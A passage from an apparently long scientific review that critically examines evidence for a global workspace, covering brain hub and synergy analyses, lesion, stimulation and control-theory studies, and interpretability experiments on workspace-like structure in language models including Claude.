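The comparison with other high-inflow regions is a good control, because it shows that inflow alone doesn't explain the damage. But the researchers had fitted the model to the same flows that defined the club, and they measured damage as a worse match to those flows. A correlation of 0.6 also leaves 64 per cent of the variance in the flows unexplained. The model's regions don't represent words, faces or plans, so deleting one can't show whether the others lose access to such content. The paper's statement that the lesions "causally" establish the club's integrative role holds only for the model.

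The coin example shows that a model can fit the recordings well and still have the wrong causal structure. A model in which X drives Y produces the same recordings of X and Y as a model in which Z drives them both. Deleting X changes Y in the first model but not in the second, and we can't tell from the recordings which result applies to the brain. Citing Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal inference, Deco and colleagues themselves note that observations alone can't distinguish causal structures that generate the same probabilities.

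Simulated lesions are still useful for making predictions. Gordon, Lynch and colleagues (2018), in *Three Distinct Sets of Connector Hubs Integrate Human Brain Function*, found three sets of connector hubs whose simulated removal affected brain networks differently. The division would be supported if real damage to these hubs had the same three effects; otherwise, the simulation or the network it used would need revision.

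### Gateways and broadcasters

Luppi and colleagues divided the workspace's function into gathering, integrating and spreading information. They assigned the gathering to "gateways" and the spreading to "broadcasters". They reasoned that gateways should have synergistic interactions with many modules, while broadcasters should have redundant ones, because broadcasting gives many modules copies of the same information.

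The researchers used resting fMRI from 100 participants in the Human Connectome Project and divided each brain into 454 regions. For every pair of regions, they computed redundancy and synergy over time. They ranked the regions by total synergy and by total redundancy, and assigned a region to the workspace if it ranked higher for synergy than for redundancy. Within the workspace, they ranked regions by their participation coefficients for synergy and for redundancy, using seven well-known brain networks and a subcortical group as modules. They classified a region as a gateway if it ranked higher for synergy and as a broadcaster if it ranked higher for redundancy.

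The gateways were mainly in the default mode network, and the broadcasters were mainly in the executive control network, especially the lateral prefrontal cortex. The executive control network is active during demanding tasks. A coarser division of the brain into 232 regions also produced this result.

This method doesn't justify calling a region a "broadcaster", because redundancy has no direction. In the dog-and-cat network, where H sends the animal's identity to five nodes, the naming node and the sound node both hold "dog", so they share redundant information with each other as well as with H. If the five receivers lie in five different modules, each can look as much like a broadcaster as H does. A region that only receives the same input as many others can look like one too. Luppi and colleagues note that common noise makes a system more redundant.

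Using ranks is also a problem because the procedure will nearly always yield both gateways and broadcasters. Unless the two rankings coincide, some regions must rank higher for synergy and others for redundancy. Luppi and colleagues point out that a region with relatively high synergy may still have more redundancy than synergy in absolute terms.

Their formula for synergy can also give a positive value for parts that never interact. It takes the information that the two pasts together carry about the joint future, and subtracts the information from whichever single past carries more:

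$$\text{Syn}(X,Y) = I(X_p,Y_p;\,X_f,Y_f) - \max\{I(X_p;\,X_f,Y_f),\; I(Y_p;\,X_f,Y_f)\}$$

where $p$ marks the past and $f$ the future. Let X and Y be two separate coins that nobody touches between the two measurements. Together, their past states carry two bits about their future states, and either one alone carries one bit. The formula therefore gives one bit of synergy between two coins that have nothing to do with each other.

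The score for independent parts therefore depends on how well each part predicts its own future, and a region whose activity changes slowly could score highly with every partner. The published map may still be right, and Luppi and colleagues cite simulations in which synergy rises with the strength of coupling between two parts. A useful control would be to shift one region's recording in time, as Deco and colleagues did, and subtract whatever synergy remains.

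To compare people with and without consciousness, Luppi and colleagues then studied 15 volunteers before, during and after propofol anaesthesia, and 22 patients with disorders of consciousness after brain injury. They used a measure of integrated information that combines synergy with information transferred between regions. Within the workspace, the consistent decreases in this measure were in gateways in the default mode network. The lateral prefrontal broadcasters showed a net increase, though this depended on the details of the analysis.

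This is evidence that some of the identified regions matter for consciousness, though the researchers avoid calling the change a cause. It gives less support to the broadcaster label, because if losing consciousness means losing broadcast, we would expect the broadcasters to be affected too.

### When the lists of regions disagree

| Source of the list | Main regions |
|---|---|
| Neuronal workspace model (1998) | Dorsolateral prefrontal and inferior parietal cortex |
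| Deco and colleagues | Precuneus, posterior and isthmus cingulate, nucleus accumbens, putamen, hippocampus, amygdala |
| Luppi and colleagues: gateways | Default mode network, including precuneus, posterior cingulate, medial prefrontal and inferior parietal cortex |
| Luppi and colleagues: broadcasters | Executive control network, especially lateral prefrontal cortex |

The clearest disagreement is over the lateral prefrontal cortex. It has a leading place in the 1998 model, and Luppi and colleagues call it a broadcaster, but it's missing from Deco and colleagues' list. Both fMRI studies used data from the Human Connectome Project, so the difference probably comes more from their definitions than from their participants. A score that subtracts outgoing flow would tend to exclude regions that broadcast and favour regions that gather information. This fits the overlap between Deco and colleagues'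 list and the gateways in the precuneus and posterior cingulate.

Both studies could therefore describe the recordings correctly and still differ on what counts as a "workspace". Their conditions also differed. Luppi and colleagues had only resting data, which they warn may overstate the role of the default mode network and understate that of the lateral prefrontal cortex. Deco and colleagues included tasks, but the lateral prefrontal cortex still didn't qualify as part of the workspace.

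Deco and colleagues argue that some subcortical regions fit the neuronal workspace because it has to integrate memory and value. The hippocampus is important for memory, and the amygdala and nucleus accumbens help to evaluate things. But in the 1998 model, the workspace exchanges signals with processors for memory and evaluation, so a region could be important for either and still be outside the workspace.

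This counts against treating any one of these lists as the workspace's established location, but it doesn't refute the neuronal workspace theory, which allows workspace neurons to be scattered over many areas. For the theory to predict a list, its defenders have to decide in advance whether the workspace should show high inflow, high outflow or both, and during which tasks.

### The synergistic core of a language model

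Murray Shanahan, who proposed the brain's connective core, and several researchers who worked on the gateway study have applied the same approach to language models. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) studied models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They gave each model prompts in six categories, from grammar correction to emotional intelligence, and recorded the activity of every attention head while the model wrote 100 tokens. The DeepSeek model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its many parallel sub-networks, called experts. For that model, they recorded the experts instead of the attention heads.

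For each head and token, they kept only the length of the head's output vector. They computed synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads, then ranked the heads by the difference, as in the brain study. The middle layers were relatively synergistic, and the early and late layers relatively redundant. In Pythia-1B, which has published snapshots from throughout its training, the pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

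They could also intervene by switching off heads. The model's predictions changed more when they did this in order of synergy than in random order. In a second experiment, they added noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter and least when it was in the most redundant quarter.

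They also retrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its answers, updating the synergistic half produced better results than updating a random half (by about 1.4 times the standard deviation across runs) or the redundant half (by about 5.0 times), with five runs per condition. With supervised training on worked solutions, results did not differ significantly among the three choices.

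These experiments show causal influence, which the brain recordings could not, but they don't show that synergy is the reason for it. The random heads could come from any layer, while the synergistic ones cluster in the middle layers, where heads might matter more for some other reason. Comparing high-synergy and low-synergy heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI consciousness, notes the parallel with the brain's synergistic core, which breaks down under anaesthesia. The parallel is in how synergy and redundancy are arranged, and it doesn't establish broadcast. The recording keeps only the length of each head's output vector, which reveals very little about the vector's content. If a head's output is (3, 4) for "dog" and (5, 0) for "cat", both vectors have a length of 5, so the recording is the same.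 Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that this number can't capture everything a head encodes, and they left out the MLP blocks.

They also analysed only pairs of heads. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains that a full decomposition over all the heads is intractable. But analysing pairs can miss the kind of integration that a workspace is supposed to perform. For example, suppose a result depends on whether an odd or even number of three heads are active, and each is active half the time, independently of the others. Any two of the heads give no information about the result, though all three together determine it.

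## Check whether well-connected parts have more causal influence

If a hub's many links give it more influence, stimulating or destroying it should affect more of the network than doing the same to a less connected part. Recordings alone can't settle this, so experimenters have to change one part and measure the effect on the others.

Evidence that wiring predicts responses doesn't show that hubs have more influence than other parts. Even if a link from A to B makes it more likely that changing A changes B, each of a hub's many links might be too weak to give it more influence overall.

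### Stimulating neurons one at a time in a worm

The most thorough comparison of wiring and influence comes from the nematode *C. elegans*. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues bred worms whose neurons respond to light. They activated one neuron at a time with a focused laser, for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and recorded calcium levels, a sign of neural activity, in the other neurons of the head. In 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head.

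They called a pair functionally connected if activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, by any route through the network. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, met this standard. Many of the others could not be classified either way, because they also failed the team's equally strict test for the absence of a response.

Pairs of neurons with a direct connection were more likely to be functionally connected than pairs linked only through other neurons, and the likelihood fell as the shortest path grew longer. Yet a large fraction of the directly wired pairs passed the test for no response. Both findings can be true. If, for example, 20 per cent of directly wired pairs responded and 4 per cent of other pairs did, the wired pairs would be five times as likely to respond, but four out of five still wouldn't.

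Randi and colleagues also simulated how signals would spread along every path in the wiring diagram. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, and with so many pairs this difference was highly significant (p = 10⁻⁸⁸). But the simulation predicted the size of each response poorly. Even after the team scaled its predictions to fit as well as possible, R² was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Agreement remained poor even when they adjusted the strengths and signs of the existing connections to match the measurements.

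One reason is that worm neurons also signal without wires, by releasing neuropeptides that diffuse to other cells. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but many neurons responded when the team activated it. Three types of neuron responded strongly even though, based on the wiring, they should not have. Their responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. Across the whole head, 53 pairs of neurons were functionally connected in ordinary worms but functionally unconnected in the mutants.

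Ranking neurons by their outgoing wires would have placed RID near the bottom. A different kind of map gave a better prediction for the neuron type AVD. Earlier researchers had used gene activity to work out which neurons release peptides that others can detect, and AVD was among the 25 most connected in that network. AVD also appeared often among the 53 pairs. This hub in the peptide network was influential in the way its connections suggested, although a map of synapses would not have included those connections.

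The atlas mainly compares pairs of neurons, so it doesn't settle whether synaptic hubs as a group have wider effects. A direct test would count how many neurons respond to each neuron and compare that number with its out-degree, ideally among neurons of similar total connection strength.

There are also reasons for caution in applying these results to other animals. The worms were immobilised, and their genetic modifications made them less active than normal. Peptides may also spread signals more effectively in such a tiny animal than in a mammal's brain. Modellers have already begun to check their simulations against the atlas. For example, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates the stimulation of individual neurons and compares the responses with those that Randi and colleagues measured.

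### When wiring predicts the response

Chemicals can also change what a fixed set of connections does. The crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a small circuit that controls stomach movements, produces different rhythms under different chemical modulators. Randi and colleagues cite it as a case in which modulation strengthens or selects some connections from a larger set. A neuron could therefore have great influence under one modulator and little under another, while its degree stays the same.

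Predictions from wiring have done better in the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the fly's central brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the charge passes a threshold. The connections come from the wiring map, and each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits its targets.

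When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which neurons respond to these tastes and are necessary for a fly to begin feeding. They used it to predict which neurons in the feeding region make motor neurons fire, then tested those predictions by activating neurons with light in real flies and observing the flies' behaviour. The model also made accurate predictions about a circuit that controls antenna grooming. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) also used wiring to constrain their predictions in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*.

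This is good evidence that wiring, combined with the signs of the connections, can predict causal influence. It seems to conflict with the worm results, but the two tests used different standards. The feeding predictions were about which neurons take part in a particular behaviour, whereas the worm simulation had to predict the size of the response in thousands of arbitrary pairs of neurons. Neuropeptides may also matter less in the fly circuits than in the worm.

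The fly model gives less support to claims about hubs because its predictions came from following signals along specific paths, and a neuron with few links can be essential to one of those paths. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* analyses how activity would spread through the fly's wiring. It found that small, largely independent groups of neurons best describe the dynamics, and that stimulating one group had little effect on neurons outside it. Signals in this model mostly stayed local, even though short paths connect almost any two fly neurons. Only experiments on real flies can show how far signals travel.

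### Electrical stimulation in patients

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. Doctors can then pass small currents through the electrodes and ask the patients what they notice. *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation* (Fox, Baek and colleagues, 2020) analysed such tests at 1,537 sites in 67 patients. A site counted as responsive if the current caused a movement or any change in experience that the patient reported. If nothing happened, the doctor raised the current up to the safe limit.

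| Brain network | Sites stimulated | Responsive sites |
|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor (touch and movement) | 291 | 55% |
| Visual | 182 | 52% |
| Salience | 210 | 50% |
| Dorsal attention | 71 | 39% |
| Frontoparietal | 169 | 32% |
| Limbic | 195 | 24% |
| Default mode | 419 | 21% |

Response rates followed a known gradient from areas that handle one sense or movement to areas that combine many kinds of information (r = 0.96 across the seven networks). Differences in current don't seem to explain this, since the highest current at silent sites averaged 6.6 milliamps in the default mode network and 6.7 in the somatomotor network. Patients also rarely imagined effects, reporting them after only 11 of 116 sham stimulations.

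The default mode network contains many of the regions that researchers have called hubs because of their high degree, yet it had the lowest response rate. This counts against a simple rule that more links mean more influence. The salience network also combines several kinds of information, but it responded almost as often as the visual network. Fox and colleagues compared networks and positions on the gradient instead of scoring each site as a hub, so their data don't show how response rates vary with degree or participation.

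A silent site may also have effects that the patient doesn't notice. *Medial temporal lobe functional connectivity predicts stimulation-induced theta power* reviews evidence from monkeys and humans that stimulation spreads along anatomical and functional connections. *Targeting intracranial electrical stimulation to network regions defined within individuals* (2025) maps each patient's networks separately and reports that stimulating them has network-level effects. Stimulating a default mode site could therefore change activity in many other regions without causing anything the patient could report.

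*Functional control of electrophysiological network architecture using direct neurostimulation in humans*, a study of 94 patients, proposes a reason why stimulating a hub might have less effect than stimulating another site. The signal from a hub may spread over so many regions that its effect in each quickly fades. Suppose each region needs 10 extra units of input before its behaviour changes. A site that sends 15 units to each of two regions changes both, while a hub that sends 1 unit to each of 30 regions changes none, although the total is the same. Even if this hypothesis about stimulation is correct, the hub's normal signals could still be effective.

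Stimulation has an even more basic limitation as a test for a workspace, because a rapid train of identical pulses carries no message about faces or plans. If a region passes on complicated patterns of activity, driving most of its neurons at once would send nothing meaningful even if the region were essential, just as pressing every key on a keyboard types nothing sensible.

### Damage to connector and high-degree locations

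Brain damage provides a different test, because it shows what the rest of the brain can't do without the damaged part. In *Network measures predict neuropsychological outcome after brain injury* (2014), Warren and colleagues studied 30 patients with damage to proposed hubs. Nineteen had damage at one of six locations with a high participation coefficient and several brain systems close together. The other eleven had damage at one of two locations with high degree. The researchers predicted that the six connector locations would matter more.

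Patients with damage at the connector locations had severe and widespread cognitive deficits, while those with damage at the high-degree locations had narrower ones. Both groups had damage to supposed hubs, so the difference suggests that how widely a region's links spread across networks predicts its influence better than how many links it has. This fits Power and colleagues' criticism of using degree to find hubs.

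The wide deficits could also have occurred because several systems lie close together, so one lesion damaged tissue belonging to each of them. To distinguish this from the loss of a hub, researchers would need to compare lesions that damage equal amounts of the same systems but differ in whether they include the connector region. The study also had no group with damage away from all proposed hubs, so it compares two kinds of hub but doesn't show that either matters more than an ordinary region.

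*Brain Network Theory Can Predict Whether Neuropsychological Outcomes Will Differ* (2017) followed up this work by asking clinical neuropsychologists to predict 30 patients' cognitive profiles from their lesion locations. It reports that the network theory can predict when outcomes will differ from what the clinicians expect. This makes the theory more useful than a restatement of what they already know about anatomy.

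Evidence from stroke supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Graph Theory Measures and Their Application to Neurosurgical Eloquence*, a review, describes a study of 75 stroke patients in which less damage to hubs predicted better cognitive function a year later. The estimates were imprecise. The study also included only patients who already had cognitive impairment after their stroke, so it missed anyone whose thinking remained normal despite hub damage.

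Some lesion studies measure changes in network scores instead of behaviour. *Macro-connectomics and microstructure predict dynamic plasticity patterns in the non-human primate brain* found that, soon after a lesion, participation coefficients fell most in regions that had been hubs or had strong functional connections to the hippocampus. A model combining both factors explained 53 per cent of the variation across the cortex. This shows how damage elsewhere affected hubs, not how much hubs affect other regions.

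Deleting a hub can even improve a network score. In simulations on macaque and cat wiring, *Identification and Classification of Hubs in Brain Networks* reports that deleting connector hubs raised the small-world index, which is high when a network combines tight clusters with short paths. Paths became longer, but clustering increased even more. The higher index is not evidence that losing a connector hub would make an animal's brain work better.

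The patient studies of stimulation and damage can be reconciled because they tested different things. Fox and colleagues tested whether a burst of current at one site is enough to cause a noticeable effect, while Warren and colleagues tested whether losing a site impairs cognition. Stimulating a region can have no noticeable effect even if cognition depends on that region. Neither test shows that a region broadcasts information, because damage to a source of constant drive would also cause widespread deficits.

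### Which nodes can control a network

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems, gives "influence" a stricter meaning. A network is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, looked for the smallest set of nodes that would need separate inputs, which they call driver nodes. They modelled each network as

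$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + Bu$$

where $x$ lists the states of the nodes, $A$ contains the strengths of their links, $u$ contains the outside inputs, and $B$ specifies which nodes receive them.

Surprisingly, a hub may be unable to control the nodes around it. Let node 1 send signals to nodes 2 and 3, with the second link twice as strong:

$$\frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_1 \qquad\qquad \frac{dx_3}{dt} = 2x_1$$

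Whatever node 1 does, node 3 changes by twice as much as node 2, so $x_3 - 2x_2$ stays constant. If both start at 0, no input to node 1 can bring both to 1. Node 1 has a large influence on the others but can't set them independently.

Liu and colleagues proved that, for almost all link strengths, the number of drivers a network needs depends only on which nodes link to which. The number comes from the largest possible set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Any node where none of these links ends needs its own input. If a network consists of a hub with links to three other nodes, the set can contain only one link because all three start at the hub, so three of the four nodes need inputs.

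In the real networks tested, drivers had an average degree similar to or significantly lower than the average for all nodes. In two standard kinds of model network, drivers were more common among low-degree nodes than among hubs. For a map of *C. elegans* with 297 neurons, the method requires inputs at 49 of them (16.5 per cent). Shuffling links while preserving each node's degree usually made little difference to the number of drivers, so the degree distribution largely determined that number.

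Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012), in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, accept the mathematics but object to an assumption behind it. In the model, a node without a link to itself keeps its state indefinitely unless another node or an outside input changes it. Real neurons return towards baseline when their input stops, and molecules in a cell break down. Cowan and colleagues show that if each node has its own general linear dynamics, a single input is almost always enough to control the network, provided it reaches a set of nodes from which signals can travel to all the others.

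In the example, suppose that a pulse of size $u$ through the hub adds $u$ to node 2 and $2u$ to node 3. Node 2 then loses half its value each second, while node 3 keeps all of it. Send a pulse of −1, wait a second, and send a pulse of 1.5:

$$x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) + 1.5 = 1 \qquad\qquad x_3 = 2(-1) + 2(1.5) = 1$$

Both nodes are now at 1, which was impossible before. The hub can now control its neighbours, even though the links are the same.

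Being able to control a network in theory may mean little in practice. If node 2 lost only 1 per cent of its value each second, the same result would need pulses of −50 and 50.5. Cowan and colleagues themselves say it is neither reasonable nor practical to conclude that one input controls any network. They argue that researchers should ask how close a system is to being uncontrollable, because that determines how large the inputs must be.

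Gates and Rocha (2016), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, found the same dependence in networks whose nodes switch on and off according to logical rules, including models of fly development, the yeast cell cycle and flower development. Methods that used only the links sometimes selected too many or too few control nodes, and could also select the wrong ones.

Driver nodes tend to avoid hubs, but this doesn't make hubs worse candidates for a workspace, because a workspace can broadcast without setting every receiver to an arbitrary state.

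### A microprocessor with a known design

Nobody can check a method's findings about a brain against a known right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple and Atari machines. They had a complete map of its 3,510 switching transistors and a simulation accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

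They first used an algorithm to group transistors by their connections in a region that contains three registers, which are small stores for numbers. The transistors in one group held a digital state in time with the chip's clock. Another group controlled whether the registers read from or wrote to a shared set of wires, called a bus. These groups correspond to something real, but an engineer with only the groups would be far from understanding how the processor works. The wiring map was much more useful for building the simulation, which was possible because the behaviour of each transistor was also known.

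Jonas and Kording then damaged the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still reached its first image. A failure could therefore come from the false signal as well as from the loss of the normal one. When damaged, 1,560 transistors each stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped one, and 1,565 stopped none.

Some of those 186 transistors belong to circuits for simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that Donkey Kong happened to use while starting up, so it would be wrong to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". The damage revealed causal influence, but the pattern of failures gave a misleading idea of what the transistors were for. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as the same sum, while they damaged it.

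Jonas and Kording also looked for a few patterns that would summarise the activity of all the transistors. Two of the six patterns they found closely followed the chip's clock, a signal that alternates between high and low to keep different circuits in step. They didn't count the clock line's connections or cut it, but it's clear from the design of such chips that the clock reaches circuits throughout the processor, and that the processor would stop without it. A wiring map and a lesion study could both make the clock look like the most important part of the chip.

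Yet the clock alternates in the same way whether the processor is adding scores or drawing a gorilla. It controls when the circuits act but carries no information about the numbers they act on. Even replacing the clock signal with its average could mislead an investigator. The resulting constant voltage would stop the chip, just as removing the signal would, and this might suggest that the clock's changes carried information about the computation.

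A transplant would correctly distinguish the clock from the shared bus. If an experimenter running Donkey Kong replaced the clock signal with one recorded at the same speed during Space Invaders, the game would continue as before. If the experimenter instead replaced the data on the bus with data recorded during Space Invaders, any register that read the bus at that moment would store the wrong number.

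## Test whether the candidate controls what happens next

A part can broadcast without coordinating anything. In the dog-and-cat network, H could send "dog" to all five nodes, and each could use it, while H also held the cat, the weather and the time of day. H would add any new item to those it already held, and its contents would not affect which node acted first.

Under global workspace theory, the workspace must also have limited room, so that contents compete for it, and its present content must affect both what enters next and which processes act. These properties, which each need a separate test, are supposed to let the workspace guide a person through a task with many steps, such as mental subtraction.

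| Property | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited room | Present more and more unrelated items and count how many the candidate holds at once | The count keeps rising |
| Competition | Put one content in, then measure how easily a second one enters | The second enters as easily as it would with the first absent |
| Control of entry | Swap the present content, keep the input the same, and record what enters next | The same content enters |
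| Control of processes | Swap the present content and record which components act next | The same components act in the same way |

The first test needs only recordings, but the others require intervening on the candidate and, for comparison, making an equally large change outside it, since any large disturbance can alter what a network does next.

### How much the J-space holds

The J-space typically contains about 25 active J-lens vectors at a time. Dehaene and Naccache, who commented on drafts of the J-space paper in May and June 2026, thought this was high. Most estimates put human working memory at three or four items, and a store that holds 25 might not create much of a bottleneck. But they suspected that the method inflated the number, because several tokens can describe different aspects of one object or scene.

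Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment that comes closer to counting ideas. Claude read lists of 80 words, and the researchers took a J-lens readout at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens at any layer in the workspace band. When the words were unrelated, only about six were present at a given comma, however many Claude had already read. At a single layer, only one or two were present.

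The smaller number may matter more for broadcast. A component at layer 79 reads the residual stream as it stands at that layer, so it can't use a word that appears only at layer 50 unless something carries the word forward. Six words spread over the band may therefore not all be available to any one component.

The ranking could lower the count. After Claude had read only "shark", the readout also contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". If every word adds four related words, five words fill all 25 places, and the readout would miss a sixth even if the model still represented it. The researchers found the same general pattern with other cut-offs, which makes this less worrying, but the exact figure of six depends on the method.

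Lists from a single category gave a very different result. Within the first few words, nearly all 80 members of the category appeared in the readout, including words that Claude had not yet read and so could hardly have been remembering. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was representing the category, using many J-lens vectors for one idea. This supports Dehaene and Naccache's suspicion about the 25 vectors. They now think the contents may be best understood as a single "state of mind", but are still unsure whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace.

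The limit applies at each token position, but attention can retrieve what earlier layers computed at earlier positions. The model can therefore still retrieve a word that has dropped out of the J-space. People have no comparable record of what they were thinking a moment ago.

### Displacement and interference between tasks

If room is limited, new content should force out old content. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with lists made of four 20-word blocks, each from a different category. Each category entered the readout at the start of its block, stayed there throughout, and disappeared within a few words of the next category's arrival. They conclude that the new category clears the old one, rather than the passage of tokens alone.

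The experiment doesn't quite separate these explanations, because each new animal in a block is also a reminder of the category. Animal words might fade just as quickly if nothing replaced them. The researchers could follow the animals with 20 tokens that belong to no category. If animal words persisted through this filler but disappeared when colours came, that would be much better evidence of displacement.

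"Displacement" also has a slightly unusual meaning in a transformer. Each token position has its own residual stream, and the model builds a new set of contents at each comma. The animals are missing from the later sets, but the colours didn't push them out of a place they had occupied.

Dehaene and Naccache asked for a test of competition between tasks. People who have to respond to two things in quick succession often respond to the second hundreds of milliseconds late. In an experiment added to the paper, Claude copied a fixed sentence while concentrating on either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or one concept and a calculation, such as 3² − 2.

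The researchers measured how often one of the two was present in the J-lens readout at tokens where the other was present. They compared this with a control in which the second measurement came from a prompt with only one of the tasks.

| Held in mind together | Both present at the same token | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46% | 53% |
| A concept and the answer to a sum | 9% | 29% |

Two concepts shared tokens about as often as the control predicts, but a concept and a calculated answer rarely did. When Claude had to handle both, the answer still reached the top five somewhere in the response in 72 per cent of trials, a moderate drop from 95 per cent when Claude had only the sum to do.

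So the two tasks interfere, but the cause is uncertain. The calculation may take up more room in the J-space because the model has to represent 9 and then 7 as well as the operation. Or both tasks may need the same attention heads to fetch their instructions, so they would compete before anything reaches the J-space. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding the concept's J-lens vector directly during the calculation. If limited room in the J-space causes the interference, the added concept should suppress the answer even though no head had to fetch it. An equally large change in a random direction should have less effect.

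### A blend that becomes a choice

Dehaene and Naccache's other main doubt was about ignition. The version of the paper they first read showed limited capacity, but it didn't show content entering the J-space suddenly and completely.

In response, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude an artificial word halfway between two others. A model turns each token into a vector before the first layer, so the researchers could mix the vectors for two countries, A and B:

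$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\, e_A$$

They put this blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and raised $\alpha$ gradually from 0 to 1. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At every layer, they measured how far the model's activity $h$ lay along the line from its activity for pure B to its activity for pure A:

$$\text{share} = \frac{(h-h_B)\cdot(h_A-h_B)}{\lVert h_A-h_B\rVert^2}$$

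If pure B gives (0, 0), pure A gives (10, 0) and the blend gives (3, 4), the share is 0.3. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens.

In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with $\alpha$, so a 30 per cent blend produced activity roughly 30 per cent of the way along the line. From about layer 38 of 100, the share stayed near 0 until $\alpha$ reached a critical value, then jumped to near 1. The J-lens readouts also start to make sense at about this depth, which is independent evidence that something changes there. Activity inside the J-space switched somewhat more sharply than the rest, and became sharp earlier.

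At the value of $\alpha$ where the blend was most ambiguous on average, responses in early layers clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the model, the J-space responses split into two groups, one near each country, while much of the remaining activity was still between them. A few layers into the middle of the workspace band, that activity split as well.

The two groups provide less independent evidence of ignition than they seem to, because they come from different sentences. Suppose the tipping point varies between sentences from 40 to 60 per cent. If each response switches within 2 percentage points of its tipping point, a 50 per cent blend puts nearly every sentence near one end or the other. If each response changes gradually over 80 points, the same blend leaves them all near the middle. The steep switch that the researchers had already found, together with ordinary differences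 between sentences, is therefore enough to produce the two groups.

The experiment also tests a choice between two countries that could fill the same place in a sentence, whereas ignition in the brain theory is about whether a content enters the workspace at all. A network that sorts its input into categories could turn a blend of two countries into a choice of one without having a store that switches from empty to full. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that found sharp boundaries of this kind in the middle layers of language models.

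Dehaene and Naccache had proposed a closer test for models that accept images. Researchers would show the model one picture at gradually increasing contrast. Activity in the early layers should rise steadily, while the corresponding content should appear in the J-space only above a threshold. The blend experiment doesn't replace this test because it keeps the total input strong throughout.

### Ignition in the brain

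The brain evidence for two-peaked responses comes from presenting the same stimulus repeatedly. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing independent of report* (Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues, 2021) reports scalp recordings of electrical activity in people listening to sounds. Starting about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the sound, the same stimulus produced strong, lasting activity on some trials and little on others. This late activity predicted what listeners reported hearing, and the split also occurred when they had no task.

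A person who has to press a button makes an all-or-none decision anyway, so a split in brain activity could reflect that decision. Finding the same split in people who are just listening makes that explanation much less likely.

Claude's computation doesn't vary in this way from trial to trial. If researchers repeat a prompt exactly, a forward pass should produce the same vectors, apart from tiny numerical differences. To imitate the listening experiment, they would need to keep the sentence fixed and add a little random noise to the blend each time. If two peaks appeared, they would then come from the model's response to one ambiguous input.

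The evidence for ignition in people is also mixed. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in *Nature*. Supporters of the two theories had agreed in advance on predictions whose failure could count against their theories. The consortium showed 256 people clearly visible pictures, including faces, objects and letters, for different lengths of time, and recorded their brain activity with fMRI, magnetoencephalography or electrodes inside the skull.

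The workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about what people saw. It also predicted a burst of ignition when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, since the content of consciousness changes both times. The researchers found information about the picture's category in the frontal cortex, and synchronised activity between frontal and early visual areas that depended on the content. But the frontal cortex carried little information about some other features of the pictures, and the second burst was generally missing.

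Supporters of the workspace theory replied that participants had no need to attend to the moment when a picture vanished, so its disappearance may not have entered the workspace. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the result, and the original predictions didn't make ignition depend on attention to the disappearance. An experiment in which people have to judge when the picture disappears could test the revised prediction. Supporters also objected that there were no unseen pictures for comparison, which does limit what the original experiment can establish about consciousness. Integrated information theory, the rival account, predicted that activity in the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, and this key prediction also failed.

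The missing burst complicates using ignition as a criterion for a workspace in a machine. A model shouldn't fail the test for lacking a response that human brains also seem to lack. The criterion would have to specify whether a workspace must ignite at every change of content or only when new content enters.

### What lets a content in

Neither a limit nor a sharp switch explains why one content enters and another doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't identified the mechanism of entry, and Butlin and colleagues make the same point in their commentary. This gap leaves open whether the J-space is a privileged stream or only a privileged set, since a shared mechanism of entry would be evidence for a stream.

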